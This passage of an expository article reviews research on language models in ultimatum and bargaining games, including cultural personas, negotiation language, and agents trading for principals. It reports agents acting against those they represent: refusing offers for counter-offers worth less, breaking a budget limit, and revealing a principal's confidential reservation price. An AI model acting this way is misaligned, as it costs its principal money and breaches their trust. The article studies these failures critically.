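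The models did better on altruism. People in countries with strong family ties reported more altruism, and six of the eight sets of simulated answers reproduced this. But as with gender, the models exaggerated a modest tendency. The real correlation was 0.27, while the six simulated ones ranged from 0.37 to 0.57.

Agreement between simulated and real answers was also weaker for poorer countries, regardless of population. The difference is statistically clear but small. In the study's regressions, a tenfold increase in income per person was associated with a correlation only about 0.02 higher. The models' errors on national differences are therefore not limited to countries that appear rarely in English text.

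Someone who says in a survey that she would punish unfairness may still accept 20 out of 100 in a bargaining game. But naming a country should be at least as likely to work in a survey as in a game, because survey questions are directly about attitudes. The poor results for negative reciprocity are therefore a reason to distrust any national persona's refusals until someone has compared them with those of real people from that country.

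### Describing a personality

Some persona prompts describe how the person behaves, so the model doesn't need to know about a culture to follow them. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, used a scale of selfishness called the Dark Factor of Personality. They gave 17 small open models one of five descriptions, from someone who puts fairness and cooperation first to someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests and is willing to harm others. Proposers could offer either half or 20% of €40. Responders always faced the 20% offer.

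Fair offers fell from 91% with the kindest personality description to 17% with the most ruthless. Acceptance stayed near 80% at every level, although the reasons the models gave changed with the description. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that a personality prompt changes what responders write without changing their motives.

A simpler explanation is that both extremes have a reason to accept. A ruthless responder wants the €8, and a kind one may not want to leave the proposer with nothing. The descriptions never mention how the person reacts to being treated unfairly, so a flat acceptance rate may be a sensible response to them. The human evidence doesn't settle this, because the paper in one place describes selfish people as more willing to accept unfair offers and in another as more likely to refuse them.

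In another accidental match, models accepted 80.0% of the unfair offers in the pooled results and people accepted 81.0%, a difference too small to be significant. This is little evidence that the models resemble people of any particular personality. The pooled comparison for proposers makes the models look too different from people. Models made fair offers 49% of the time and people 81%, but the researchers gave each of the five descriptions to equal numbers of agents, and ruthless people are presumably rarer than one in five.

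Other studies have used looser descriptions, such as the greedy, fair and selfless players in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*. Ferraz and colleagues accept that such prompts can shift a model's choices in the ultimatum game, but note that these studies rarely compare several models with real people. Without that comparison, a study can't show whether a "greedy" model bargains as greedy people do.

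### Giving each agent a real person's traits

*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) bases its agents on measurements of real people instead of descriptions. Each of its 1,000 agents has the age, gender and test results of one participant in an American study. The tests used real money to measure 21 traits, including altruism, patience, trust, dislike of having less than others and willingness to punish. The agents divided 100 coins, and the paper compares their choices with those of people in a separate ultimatum experiment.

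Without traits, all three models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins. With traits, they accepted low offers less often, and acceptance rose gradually with offer size, as it does among people. The table shows how far each model's choices were from the human distribution, so lower numbers mean a closer match. The numbers can be compared within a role but not between roles.

| Model | Proposer: no traits | Proposer: 6 traits | Proposer: 21 traits | Responder: no traits | Responder: 6 traits | Responder: 21 traits |
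|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With the better set of traits, the distance fell by 58 to 69% for responders but only by 14 to 33% for proposers. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that proposing is harder to steer because a proposer must also predict how someone else will react. In contrast, Ferraz and colleagues found that proposers changed a great deal and responders hardly changed. The content of the prompts could explain the difference, since a measured dislike of having less applies fairly directly to a responder's decision about a low offer, whereas a description of general selfishness mostly guides a proposer.

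Traits such as dislike of having less than others are close to what the ultimatum game measures, so the researchers supplied much of the answer in the prompt, which limits what the result shows. Some of the improvement may also have come from making the agents different from one another, because the agents without traits all had the same prompt and ran with the models' randomness turned off. Giving the agents invented traits with a realistic spread would show how much the real measurements contributed.

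The approach is still more promising than naming a country, at least for responders, because it uses data about a group's members instead of the model's generalizations about the group. But someone has to collect that data first. These participants were all in the United States, and comparable measurements for the Tsimane or the Au would require fieldwork about as demanding as running the ultimatum game itself.

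### Simulated people who are too alike

Simulated populations usually vary less than real ones (under-dispersion). In the virtual preference survey, the simulated people within a country had, on average, about a tenth as many different altruism scores as real respondents and about a seventh as many different negative reciprocity scores. DeepSeek-V3 gave all its simulated people in Botswana the same altruism score.

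These ratios somewhat overstate the problem because missing answers in the real survey were filled in with estimates, which created extra values. Trust is a cleaner comparison because it was measured with a single question that had 11 possible answers. Even on that question, the most varied model gave only about seven of the 11 answers in a typical country.

The synthetic cultural agents have a different version of this problem. Each society has one "representative" agent, and its 100 answers differ only because the model samples words at random. An agent that refuses a low offer 77% of the time would look identical, in a single round of the game, to a population in which 77 people in 100 always refuse and the others always accept, but the two would differ in repeated rounds with the same responder.

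Variety matters especially for rejection thresholds, because a proposer's earnings depend on how many people refuse each offer. In the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, thresholds range from 0 to 44% of the pie and average about 22%. If a model reproduced that average but gave everyone the same threshold, offering 22 out of 100 would seem to earn the proposer 78 every time. In the mixed population, only the 30% with a threshold of zero would accept that offer, so it would earn about 23 on average. Offering 33 would earn 60 on average.

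A proposer therefore needs to know the spread of thresholds as well as the average. Asking a model to describe the spread may work better than asking it to play many individuals, since the newer models that Huang and colleagues tested described human play better than they reproduced it. Researchers could ask a model how the Hadza would respond and compare its answer with the refusals recorded in the field, although this test would unfairly favour a model trained on accounts of those refusals.

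## Does the language of the negotiation change the deal?

Language models can bargain differently when only the language of the negotiation changes. In one experiment, models accepted fewer offers in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English. In another, they closed far more sales in Korean. Switching language changes several things at once, though it may look like a subtler way to invoke a culture than giving a model a nationality to play. Neither experiment compared the models with people who speak those languages.

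### English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 games, each between two different models, using GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old. The rules were always in English. For the Indian languages, the prompt included an extra line instructing each model to "speak and bargain only in" the language and to "negotiate accordingly". The models complied in about 90 to 98% of turns.

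In the ultimatum game, the players divided 100 units and could go back and forth before settling. The first row below shows the main results. The other rows come from a check in which Sinha and colleagues reworded the extra line twice in English and then wrote it in the target language.

| Extra line | Accepted: English | Accepted: Hindi | Accepted: Gujarati | Accepted: Punjabi | First offer: English | First offer: Punjabi |
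|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 43.3 | 38.0 |
| First rewording | 93.3% | 87.5% | 78.3% | 70.0% | 41.4 | 37.4 |
| Second rewording | 93.3% | 89.2% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 43.0 | 39.1 |
| In the target language | 91.9% | 83.7% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 42.8 | 41.1 |

The lower acceptance in Gujarati and Punjabi is the most solid result. It was significant with every wording, and the gap grew when the wording changed. Hindi differed significantly from English only when the extra line was in Hindi.

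The finding that first offers are lower in Punjabi is less certain. They were significantly below the English ones with the original line and the second rewording, but not with the first rewording or the line in Punjabi. The first rewording may have had too few games to show a significant difference, since its gap of 4 units is close to the original 5. With the line in Punjabi, the gap shrank to less than 2 units.

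Sinha and colleagues also report longer negotiations in all three Indian languages. In the check, however, length did not differ significantly with the first rewording, and the Indian-language negotiations were shorter than the English ones when the line was in the target language.

The payoffs in this game are hard to interpret. A refusal should leave both players with nothing. But with the first rewording in Punjabi, responders accepted 70% of the time, and the two average payoffs still add up to about 97 out of 100. Either some negotiations counted as refusals ended in a deal anyway, or the calculation credited refused money to a player. The acceptance rates may therefore make breakdowns in bargaining look more common than they were.

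Language mattered less when the models haggled over a price. The buyer's maximum price was 20 units above the seller's minimum. Sellers captured 7.1 of those units in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages, but the differences were not significant. At least 97% of these negotiations ended in a deal in every language. Which model was selling mattered far more. In English, GPT-4o captured nearly all of the 20 units as seller, while GPT-3.5 captured less than one.

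In a third game, the models swapped two kinds of resource. They traded about 16 units in English and nearly 19 in each Indian language, but both sides ended up with about the same total as before.

In all three games, the English versions had no matching instruction. A fair control would have told the models to bargain only in English and to negotiate accordingly. The word "accordingly" could also invite a model to act out its idea of a Punjabi bargainer, which would make the instruction partly a persona prompt.

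### English and Korean

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 second-hand listings, including cars, phones and housing. Each side had a private target price. The seller opened at the listed price, and the two sides alternated for up to 16 turns. Some sellers needed cash urgently. Buyers were cooperative, headstrong or neutral (given no personality instruction).

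Eom and Khandwekar ran 432 negotiations, half in each language, and could use 430 of them. They repeated the whole experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash. The table shows how often the two sides agreed.

| Buyer | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% | 48.6% | 63.9% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
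| All | 52.5% | 77.3% | 34.7% | 48.6% |

With Gemini, language made no difference for cooperative buyers, who nearly always reached a deal, but a very large difference for neutral ones. With Qwen, the gain was similar for all three kinds of buyer. Repeating the experiment with Qwen therefore supports the direction of the overall effect but not its dependence on the buyer's persona. That support is modest, because the 95% interval for Qwen's 14-point gain runs from zero to 29 points. The models spoke English in 12 of Qwen's Korean negotiations, but excluding these did not change the estimate.

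Much of Gemini's gain also comes from the odd behavior of its English buyers. When the seller was in no hurry, neutral English buyers reached a deal in only 4 of 36 negotiations. In 28 of the 32 failures, the buyer treated its target price as a hard limit and walked away, typically within eight turns. Headstrong English buyers did slightly better, perhaps because their instructions mentioned conceding to avoid losing the deal.

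To compare different items, Eom and Khandwekar put every price on a scale from the buyer's target to the seller's:

position = (price − buyer's target) / (seller's target − buyer's target)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buyer's target is $80 and the seller's is $120, so a price of $100 has a position of 0.5. On this item, the average buyer's opening offer would be only about $1 higher in Korean than in English. After that, the seller would come down about $14 further in Korean, while the buyer would come up about $3 less. The difference between the languages therefore arose during the bargaining, mostly on the seller's side. Qwen's sellers also conceded more in Korean, by about $5 on the same item.

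### Why the agreed prices are a selected sample

The average agreed price with Gemini had a position of 0.51 in English and 0.26 in Korean, which would be about $101 and $91 for the invented item. These averages include only completed deals, and language changed which negotiations were completed, so the $10 difference is not enough to conclude that buyers get a discount in Korean.

Average prices can differ between languages even when every deal that closes in both has the same price. For example, an easy negotiation might close at $100 in both English and Korean, while a hard one fails in English but closes at $84 in Korean because the seller gives way. The average price would then be $100 in English and $92 in Korean. Eom and Khandwekar therefore use prices only to describe the deals that models reached. Only two of the 12 listings produced a deal under every combination of language, urgency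 and persona.

Their results for cooperative buyers largely avoid this problem, because nearly all of those negotiations ended in a deal in both languages. When the seller was in no hurry, the average position was 0.94 in English and 0.70 in Korean. When the seller needed cash, it was 0.75 in English and 0.43 in Korean. Selection can explain very little of these gaps, so Gemini probably agreed to lower prices in Korean for the same items. Each average comes from only about 36 deals over 12 listings, and the paper does not test them separately.

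Sinha and colleagues' price game also had little selection, and it showed no significant effect. Agreement was lower in Gujarati and Punjabi in one study but higher in Korean in the other. These results don't contradict each other, since the models and games differ, but they rule out a general rule that models become tougher or softer outside English.

### The language a model reasons in

A model may negotiate in one language and reason in another. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2026) had models play three cooperative and bargaining games against themselves in English, German and Italian. Open models mostly reasoned in English, even when negotiating in another language. They kept to German in only 6% of their reasoning messages when negotiating in German, and to Italian in 3% when negotiating in Italian. Claude 4, the only commercial model whose reasoning was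 available, stayed in the language of the game 84% of the time.

Turning reasoning on affected scores much more than changing the language did. With reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 95 out of 100 in English, 94 in German and 88 in Italian. Without it, the averages were 63, 57 and 64. These scores combine rule-following with the quality of the outcome, so they are a weak measure of fairness. A pair of models can score well in a bargaining game with a lopsided deal, as long as no value is wasted.

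The language a model reasons in can still change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to advise a fictional country that was already winning a board-game war and could launch a nuclear weapon without fear of retaliation. The experiment varied the prompt language and the required reasoning language independently, with 30 runs for each combination.

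| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

Most of the effect came from the reasoning language. However, the scenario is very different from haggling over a bicycle, and several other models launched almost every time in any language. For research on negotiation, the most useful part of the experiment is its design, which separates two things that normally change together. The experiment also shows why Sinha and colleagues needed a better English control. Adding the instruction to reason in English raised launches from 40% to 93%, so an instruction about language can change behaviour even when the language stays the same.

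### Is any of this culture?

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The most cooperative language differed from model to model. Although the game isn't bargaining, this is evidence against the idea that models learn a community's bargaining norms along with its language, for example from Korean text that records how Korean speakers haggle. If they did, models trained on similar text should shift in similar ways. The companies' different training methods could hide a shared norm, but the results can be explained without one.

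Naming a culture and using its language also have different effects. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models 600 questions about personal conflicts. When the models answered in English as a "native speaker" of another language, they recommended confrontation more often than when they answered in that language. At least one method must therefore misrepresent how speakers would respond. Won and Hu caution that only a comparison with actual speakers could show which method is closer to their responses.

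A more ordinary explanation is that the models are less competent in some languages, and this fits the Indian-language results fairly well. The models probably saw less Gujarati and Punjabi than Hindi in training, and Hindi showed the smallest drop in acceptance. First offers also varied more in all three languages than in English, and most of all in Punjabi, as one would expect if the models understood the situation less reliably in those languages. Such gaps exist in other tasks. On *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a reasoning test in 43 languages, a Claude model was 5.1 percentage points less accurate in Thai than in English. Competence explains the Korean results less well. Gemini reached more deals in Korean, and the only two negotiations that Eom and Khandwekar had to discard as unreadable were in English.

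Translated instructions may also read more strongly or mean something slightly different. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, for example, the Arabic and Chinese prompts list the payoffs as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward, so a model that took the goal literally might seek the largest penalty. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five versions as five different prompts and draw no conclusions about culture. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), an earlier study of a public goods game, found that cooperation collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English and took this as a sign that models interpret free-riding more pessimistically in Vietnamese. Without a check on the translations, a difference in wording is just as plausible an explanation.

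In the Korean experiment, the personality and urgency instructions were translated along with the conversation. Eom and Khandwekar acknowledge that the Korean text for a headstrong buyer may not be as forceful as the English. But neutral buyers and unhurried sellers had no such instructions, so this can't explain why they agreed 11% of the time in English and 50% in Korean. The remaining possible cause is the sentence that gives each side its target price. If "target price" sounds more like a limit in English and more like a hope in Korean, that would explain why English buyers walked away more often. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by telling buyers in both languages whether they may pay more than their target.

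Finally, a language's politeness conventions could keep a negotiation going by making refusals easier to take. Eom and Khandwekar had a separate model label each turn that might offend the other side, such as a rejection or a counter-offer. Korean sellers softened 11.7% of these turns and English sellers 3.6%, while buyers softened about half of theirs in both languages. Even among Korean sellers, politeness looks too rare to explain most of a 25-point gain in agreement, though nobody formally checked the labels against human judgement. Language can also affect decisions that involve no opponent. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models weighed money against a user's inconvenience, and changing the prompt's language from English altered their decisions more than any other change to the prompt.

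For the Indian languages, the models' weaker competence is at least as good an explanation as learned norms. For Korean, the wording of the target price is the most obvious explanation to rule out first. The differences may have more than one cause, and a model might have learned its politeness from the same text as its norms.

### A design that could tell

Eom and Khandwekar always changed the instruction language and the interaction language together, so they measured only two of the four possible combinations.

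| | Talk in English | Talk in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in English | 52.5% agreed | not measured |
| Instructions in Korean | not measured | 77.3% agreed |

The instructions would be responsible for the agreement rate of about 77% if models with Korean instructions still reached it when talking in English, and the conversation would be responsible if models with English instructions reached it when talking in Korean. Sinha and colleagues kept the instructions in English in their main experiment and still found lower acceptance, which suggests that the language of the conversation can matter on its own, although their extra line complicates this.

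Eom and Khandwekar also propose pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, and the reverse. This would show whether sellers concede more because they are speaking Korean themselves or because the buyer is speaking it. If a model reasons before it replies, the experiment should also vary the language it reasons in, as Touchent did.

A few additions would separate the remaining explanations. Several independent translations of each instruction would show how much the results depend on one translator's choices. Asking the models what each side gets if an offer is refused would test whether they understand the game equally well in each language. The two sides could also exchange only prices. If the Korean advantage then disappeared, the conversation would have caused it, through politeness or persuasion. If the advantage survived, politeness could not be the main cause.

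None of this would establish a cultural norm without data from human negotiators. Korean speakers in Korea and English speakers in the United States would have to bargain over the same items, with the same targets and instructions as the models. One pair of languages would not be enough, because a model's shift would match the direction of the human difference half the time by chance. If researchers compared ten languages with English and each match were an independent coin toss, all ten would match only about once in a thousand times.

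The human sample should also include bilingual people randomly assigned to bargain in one language or the other. If Korean-English bilinguals bargained the same way in both languages, a difference between the two national groups would come from the communities, not the language. A model that reproduced the national difference would then be using the language as a cue for which group to imitate.

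## What does this mean for people who let a model negotiate for them?

An agent that follows the wrong fairness norm can cost its principal money in two ways. It may give away more than the other side would have required, or it may offer so little that the other side refuses. If it offers a share s of the pie, the principal can expect to earn

expected payoff = (1 − s) × (chance that the responder accepts s)

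### What the wrong offer costs

The field experiments give a rough idea of both losses. Henrich and colleagues counted offers of 20% of the pie or less as low. The table applies each group's refusal rate for low offers to a pie of 100. It assumes that responders refuse offers of 10 and 20 equally often and always accept 50.

| Responders | Low offers refused | Earnings from offering 10 | Earnings from offering 20 | Earnings from offering 50 |
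|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 1 of 10 | 81 | 72 | 50 |
| Hadza, smaller camps | 5 of 16 | 62 | 55 | 50 |
| Hadza, largest camp | 4 of 5 | 18 | 16 | 50 |

With Machiguenga responders, an agent that always offers half earns 50 out of 100, when it could earn 72 by offering 20. GPT-4, which offered half every time in one experiment, would have made this mistake. In the largest Hadza camp, the mistake is to offer too little. An agent that offers 10 gets nothing four times out of five and earns 18 on average. GPT-5 mini, with an average offer below 8%, would do about as badly.

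An offer of 10 earns more than an equal split if more than about 56% of responders accept it, since 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. For an offer of 20, the figure is 62.5%. So a principal only needs to know whether more than about four in ten responders would refuse, not the population's exact threshold.

Even that can be hard to find out. In the smaller Hadza camps, low offers would have earned more than equal ones, so an agent with an accurate description of "the Hadza" could still choose an offer that earns less. The samples are also tiny. If only two of the five responders in the largest camp had refused an offer of 10, rather than four, that offer would have earned 54 on average.

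These sums are illustrations from anonymous games that people played once. In most real negotiations, people can follow a refused offer with a better one, which makes a low opening offer less risky, although a reputation for stinginess adds to the risk.

### Agents that bargain with each other

The largest test of negotiating agents is a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026). In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which bargained with one another in 180,098 negotiations over the prices of a table and a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

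Agents with warmer prompts earned more overall because they reached more deals. In completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached agreement, but they did so less often. In the formula above, warmth raises the chance of acceptance and lowers the share the principal keeps.

According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), an agent called "The Art of the Deal" was prompted to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it earned little. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was prompted to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well on both deals and earnings.

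These results are about tone rather than how the money is divided, and a warm agent can still ask for 70%. Warmth also wasn't assigned to the prompts at random, so people who wrote warm ones may have been better negotiators in other ways. The competition supports the advice to avoid needless hostility, but it can't show that an agent that makes fairer ultimatum offers earns more.

Aggressive offers can be profitable when the proposer loses little from a refusal. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, players traded coloured chips that each of them valued differently. The players included 216 people, several language models, and Bayesian agents, which are statistical programs built for the game. The Bayesian agents gained the most, although other players often refused their aggressive proposals. Presumably the agents lost little from each refusal because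 they could propose another trade.

### A model across the table from people

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka divide 100 points over ten rounds, some with each other and some with GPT-5.4. The second player could refuse the opening offer and make a counter-offer. If the first player refused the counter-offer, she made a final offer. Each delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

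If both players cared only about points, the first player would open by offering 16. At the final stage she could demand all 100, worth 36 after two delays. To satisfy her one stage earlier, the second player would have to offer her 60, which is also worth 36 after one delay. That would leave the second player with 40, worth 16 after the delay, so the second player should accept 16 at the start.

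GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games. This is close to what students offer in the one-shot ultimatum game, and far above 16. The offer was probably still sensible, because people refused about 14% of GPT-5.4's below-half offers in the ordinary version of the game. People offered GPT-5.4 about 38 on average and each other about 42.

In one-shot games, GPT-5.4 was also less willing than most of the older models to accept low offers. In the ordinary version it refused 20 of 130 opening offers. Its counter-offers left it 42 points on average, worth about 17 after the delay, and all 20 were worth less to it than the offer it had just refused. The people who refused GPT-5.4's offers did the same in all 18 cases. An agent that bargains this way leaves the person it represents with less, for the sake of a fairness norm that person may not hold.

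In another version, GPT-5.4's earnings could become part of a participant's payment. People then accepted about 98% of its below-half offers. Fu and colleagues attribute this to concern for the person who might benefit. That would suggest that agents should make clear that they are bargaining for someone. But participants were told only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted because they thought they were helping themselves.

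### Real belongings and real money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed 69 people about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and their agents then haggled without consulting them. Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In the one that counted, agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

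Two of the other versions assigned each person either Opus or the weaker Haiku 4.5 at random. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid about $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences, since the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these versions and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the trades Haiku made.

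The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and both models are now old. Still, it is worrying that people didn't notice when they got a worse deal, because their dissatisfaction would be the most obvious check on a bad agent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar but smaller gap in simulated retail sales, where buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more.

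Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for almost all of the extra $6. Some of them may have had better things to sell.

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), reached a different conclusion about instructions. In their experimental market, people wrote the instructions for their own buying and selling agents, and the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Who wrote the instructions affected the results as much as, and often more than, the information or code that the agents shared. The two experiments are compatible because the prompts in Project Deal came from interviews that Claude conducted, which probably evened out differences in people's skill at instructing a model, and because Anthropic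 tested only whether an aggressive style helped.

One-shot fairness therefore predicts some features of these negotiations, such as GPT-5.4's opening offer of 40, but it poorly predicts what a principal will earn. Earnings also depend on the model's ability, the other agent, the instructions and how much is lost if an offer is refused. None of these studies measured a model's ultimatum offers and then checked whether they predicted its prices.

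### Many principals with the same model

People who would accept very little get better offers when proposers can't tell them apart from people who would refuse. In Fehr and Schmidt's mixture of responders, even a selfish proposer does best by offering everyone 33 out of 100. If all these people let the same model respond for them, and it accepts 1 out of 100 as GPT-4o did, a proposer who knows this can offer everyone 1.

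A large company would learn this quickly, because it might deal with thousands of customers' agents and see the same responses repeatedly, while each customer sees only her own negotiation. Companies that use agents face a similar risk. As Liang and Xu point out, automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could never afford to negotiate with individually, so a systematic error affects all of those contracts.

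The results of Imas and colleagues suggest that principals can reduce the uniformity by giving different instructions, but some people are much better at this than others. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), Imas and colleagues call this skill "machine fluency" and warn that it may be a new source of inequality.

Two users of the same model could also get different deals because they use different languages. If the lower prices that Gemini agreed to in Korean carried over to a real market, a Korean-speaking buyer would pay less than an English-speaking one for the same item, and a Korean-speaking seller would receive less. Users would be unlikely to notice, since each would see a negotiation in only one language.

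### What people expect of a delegate

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou asked representative samples of 1,153 people in the United Kingdom and 1,505 in the United States how appropriate they found the choices of a model that acts for someone. Participants rated each choice on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from −1 to 1. A participant could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of.

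The British participants rated every way of dividing £10 in the dictator game. They rated giving half as the most appropriate choice, whether a person or a model made the decision. But they rated every gift from nothing to £7 lower when a model made the decision than when a person did. The gap was 0.21 for a gift of £4.

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people object more to stinginess from a model than from a person. But ratings for an equal split were also 0.20 lower for the model, so much of the gap may come from a dislike of handing such decisions to a machine, however fair the result.

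The American participants considered a model's refusals on someone's behalf in the ultimatum game about as appropriate as a person's own. So people seem willing to let an agent turn down an unfair offer, but many of the models tested as responders would not turn one down.

When the model was the proposer, participants found it no more appropriate to refuse its low offers than a person's. They found it more appropriate to refuse a model's generous offers than a person's, by 0.12 for an offer of 6 out of 10 and 0.17 for an offer of everything. Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that a delegate shouldn't be too generous with its principal's money. This evidence is indirect because participants rated the refusal, not the offer. In the British experiment, participants found giving away £8 or more no less appropriate for a model than for a person.

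People's behavior may also differ from what they approve of. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues (2025) in which people demanded more from a model than from a person, and one by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people refused an AI's low offers more often but its generous ones less often. In Osaka, people refused low offers from GPT-5.4 and from other people at about the same rate.

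All the participants came from two rich Western countries, a limitation Niszczota and Antoniou acknowledge. Nobody has asked the same questions in a place where people refuse hyper-fair offers or accept very low ones. An Au responder, for example, might be far more troubled by an agent that accepts 70% on her behalf than by one that refuses it.

### Whose norm should the agent follow?

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) summarises American agency law as requiring a human agent to be loyal to the principal, stay within its authority, keep the principal's secrets, and be candid and diligent. On this view, the agent should apply the principal's fairness norm even if it costs her money. One participant in Project Deal wanted his agent to be nice because it would be dealing with his colleagues, so an agent that bargained with them for every dollar would have served him badly. The case for applying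 the principal's norm is stronger for the Au responder, because she, not the agent, would owe the debt.

The principal's fairness norm is hard to find out. A guess based on her nationality will often be wrong, because most of the variation in offers is between members of the same group. The principal should therefore state her norm. If the other side has a different one, the deal may fail, so the agent should warn her when that seems likely.

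A principal who mainly wants a good price might prefer an agent that adapts to the counterpart's norm. The calculation with the Machiguenga and the Hadza shows how much this could earn. Adapting could also prevent accidental insults between people who misjudge each other, as the German and Egyptian students did.

But an agent can predict what the counterpart will accept without adopting her norm, and a selfish agent would use the prediction against her. It would offer the Machiguenga 10 and people in the largest Hadza camp about half. People who don't punish low offers would get less. If companies' agents did this across whole markets, communities that tolerate bad offers would pay higher prices than those that reject them. Using a group's norm to decide how to make an offer politely seems much easier to defend than using it to set the price.

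A common rule of equal division would avoid this discrimination. British participants also approved of equal division most, and a shared rule could prevent agents from making each other worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents who each maximise their own side's gains can produce outcomes that harm everyone, and that a mediator could help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two accommodating agents get 50 each, a tough agent gets 60 from an accommodating one, and two tough agents get 45 each because they sometimes fail to agree. Every principal is better off with a tough agent whatever the other side does, so both choose one and get 45 instead of 50.

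Equal division is less neutral than it sounds. Someone who would get 60 without a deal loses 10 by accepting an equal split of 100. Even when neither side would get anything without a deal, the rule imposes one population's idea of fairness on others. Splitting the gains from a sale equally also requires knowing the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, and each has a reason to lie. A mediator can make an equal split easier to carry out, but can't make people agree that it is fair. The rule is most reasonable when the two sides are in similar positions and have both accepted it.

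The last possibility is that the agent should have no norm of its own and simply follow instructions. This keeps the developer's values out of a private bargain and makes the principal responsible for what she asks for. But few instructions cover every situation. The interviews in Project Deal took less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. When the instructions don't say how much to offer, the agent falls back on a default that comes from its developer, whether by choice or by accident. That default could be half of the pie or less than a tenth, depending on the model.

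Putting the principal's instructions first is the most defensible of these approaches, because she bears the consequences and can be asked what she wants. It works only if she knows what the agent will do in situations her instructions don't cover. Developers could help by publishing each model's default offers and thresholds, measured in several languages.

### Setting a limit and keeping it secret

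The simplest safeguard is a reservation price, the worst price the user would accept. A limit in the prompt isn't always enough. Stanford HAI describes an agent that had a $500 budget for an iPhone and paid $900.

Liu tested how well 17 open models keep to such limits in 1,435 simulated disputes and sales, from refunds to rental deposits. A scripted opponent made offers and answered the model's. A model counted as fully faithful if it reached the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. The table shows seven of the models.

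| Model | Agreed to worse than the limit | Revealed the limit | Fully faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 1% | 2% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 1% | 48% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 3% | 18% | 38% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 3% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 26% | 2% | 7% |

Most of the models kept to the limit, but many told the other side what it was. In one dispute with an internet provider, the principal wanted a credit of at least $145. The provider offered $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its principal would complain to the regulator unless the provider agreed to at least $145, and the provider gave exactly $145.

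To measure what such a sentence costs, Liu put each deal on a scale:

surplus = (value of the deal − limit) / (best value a faithful agent could get − limit)

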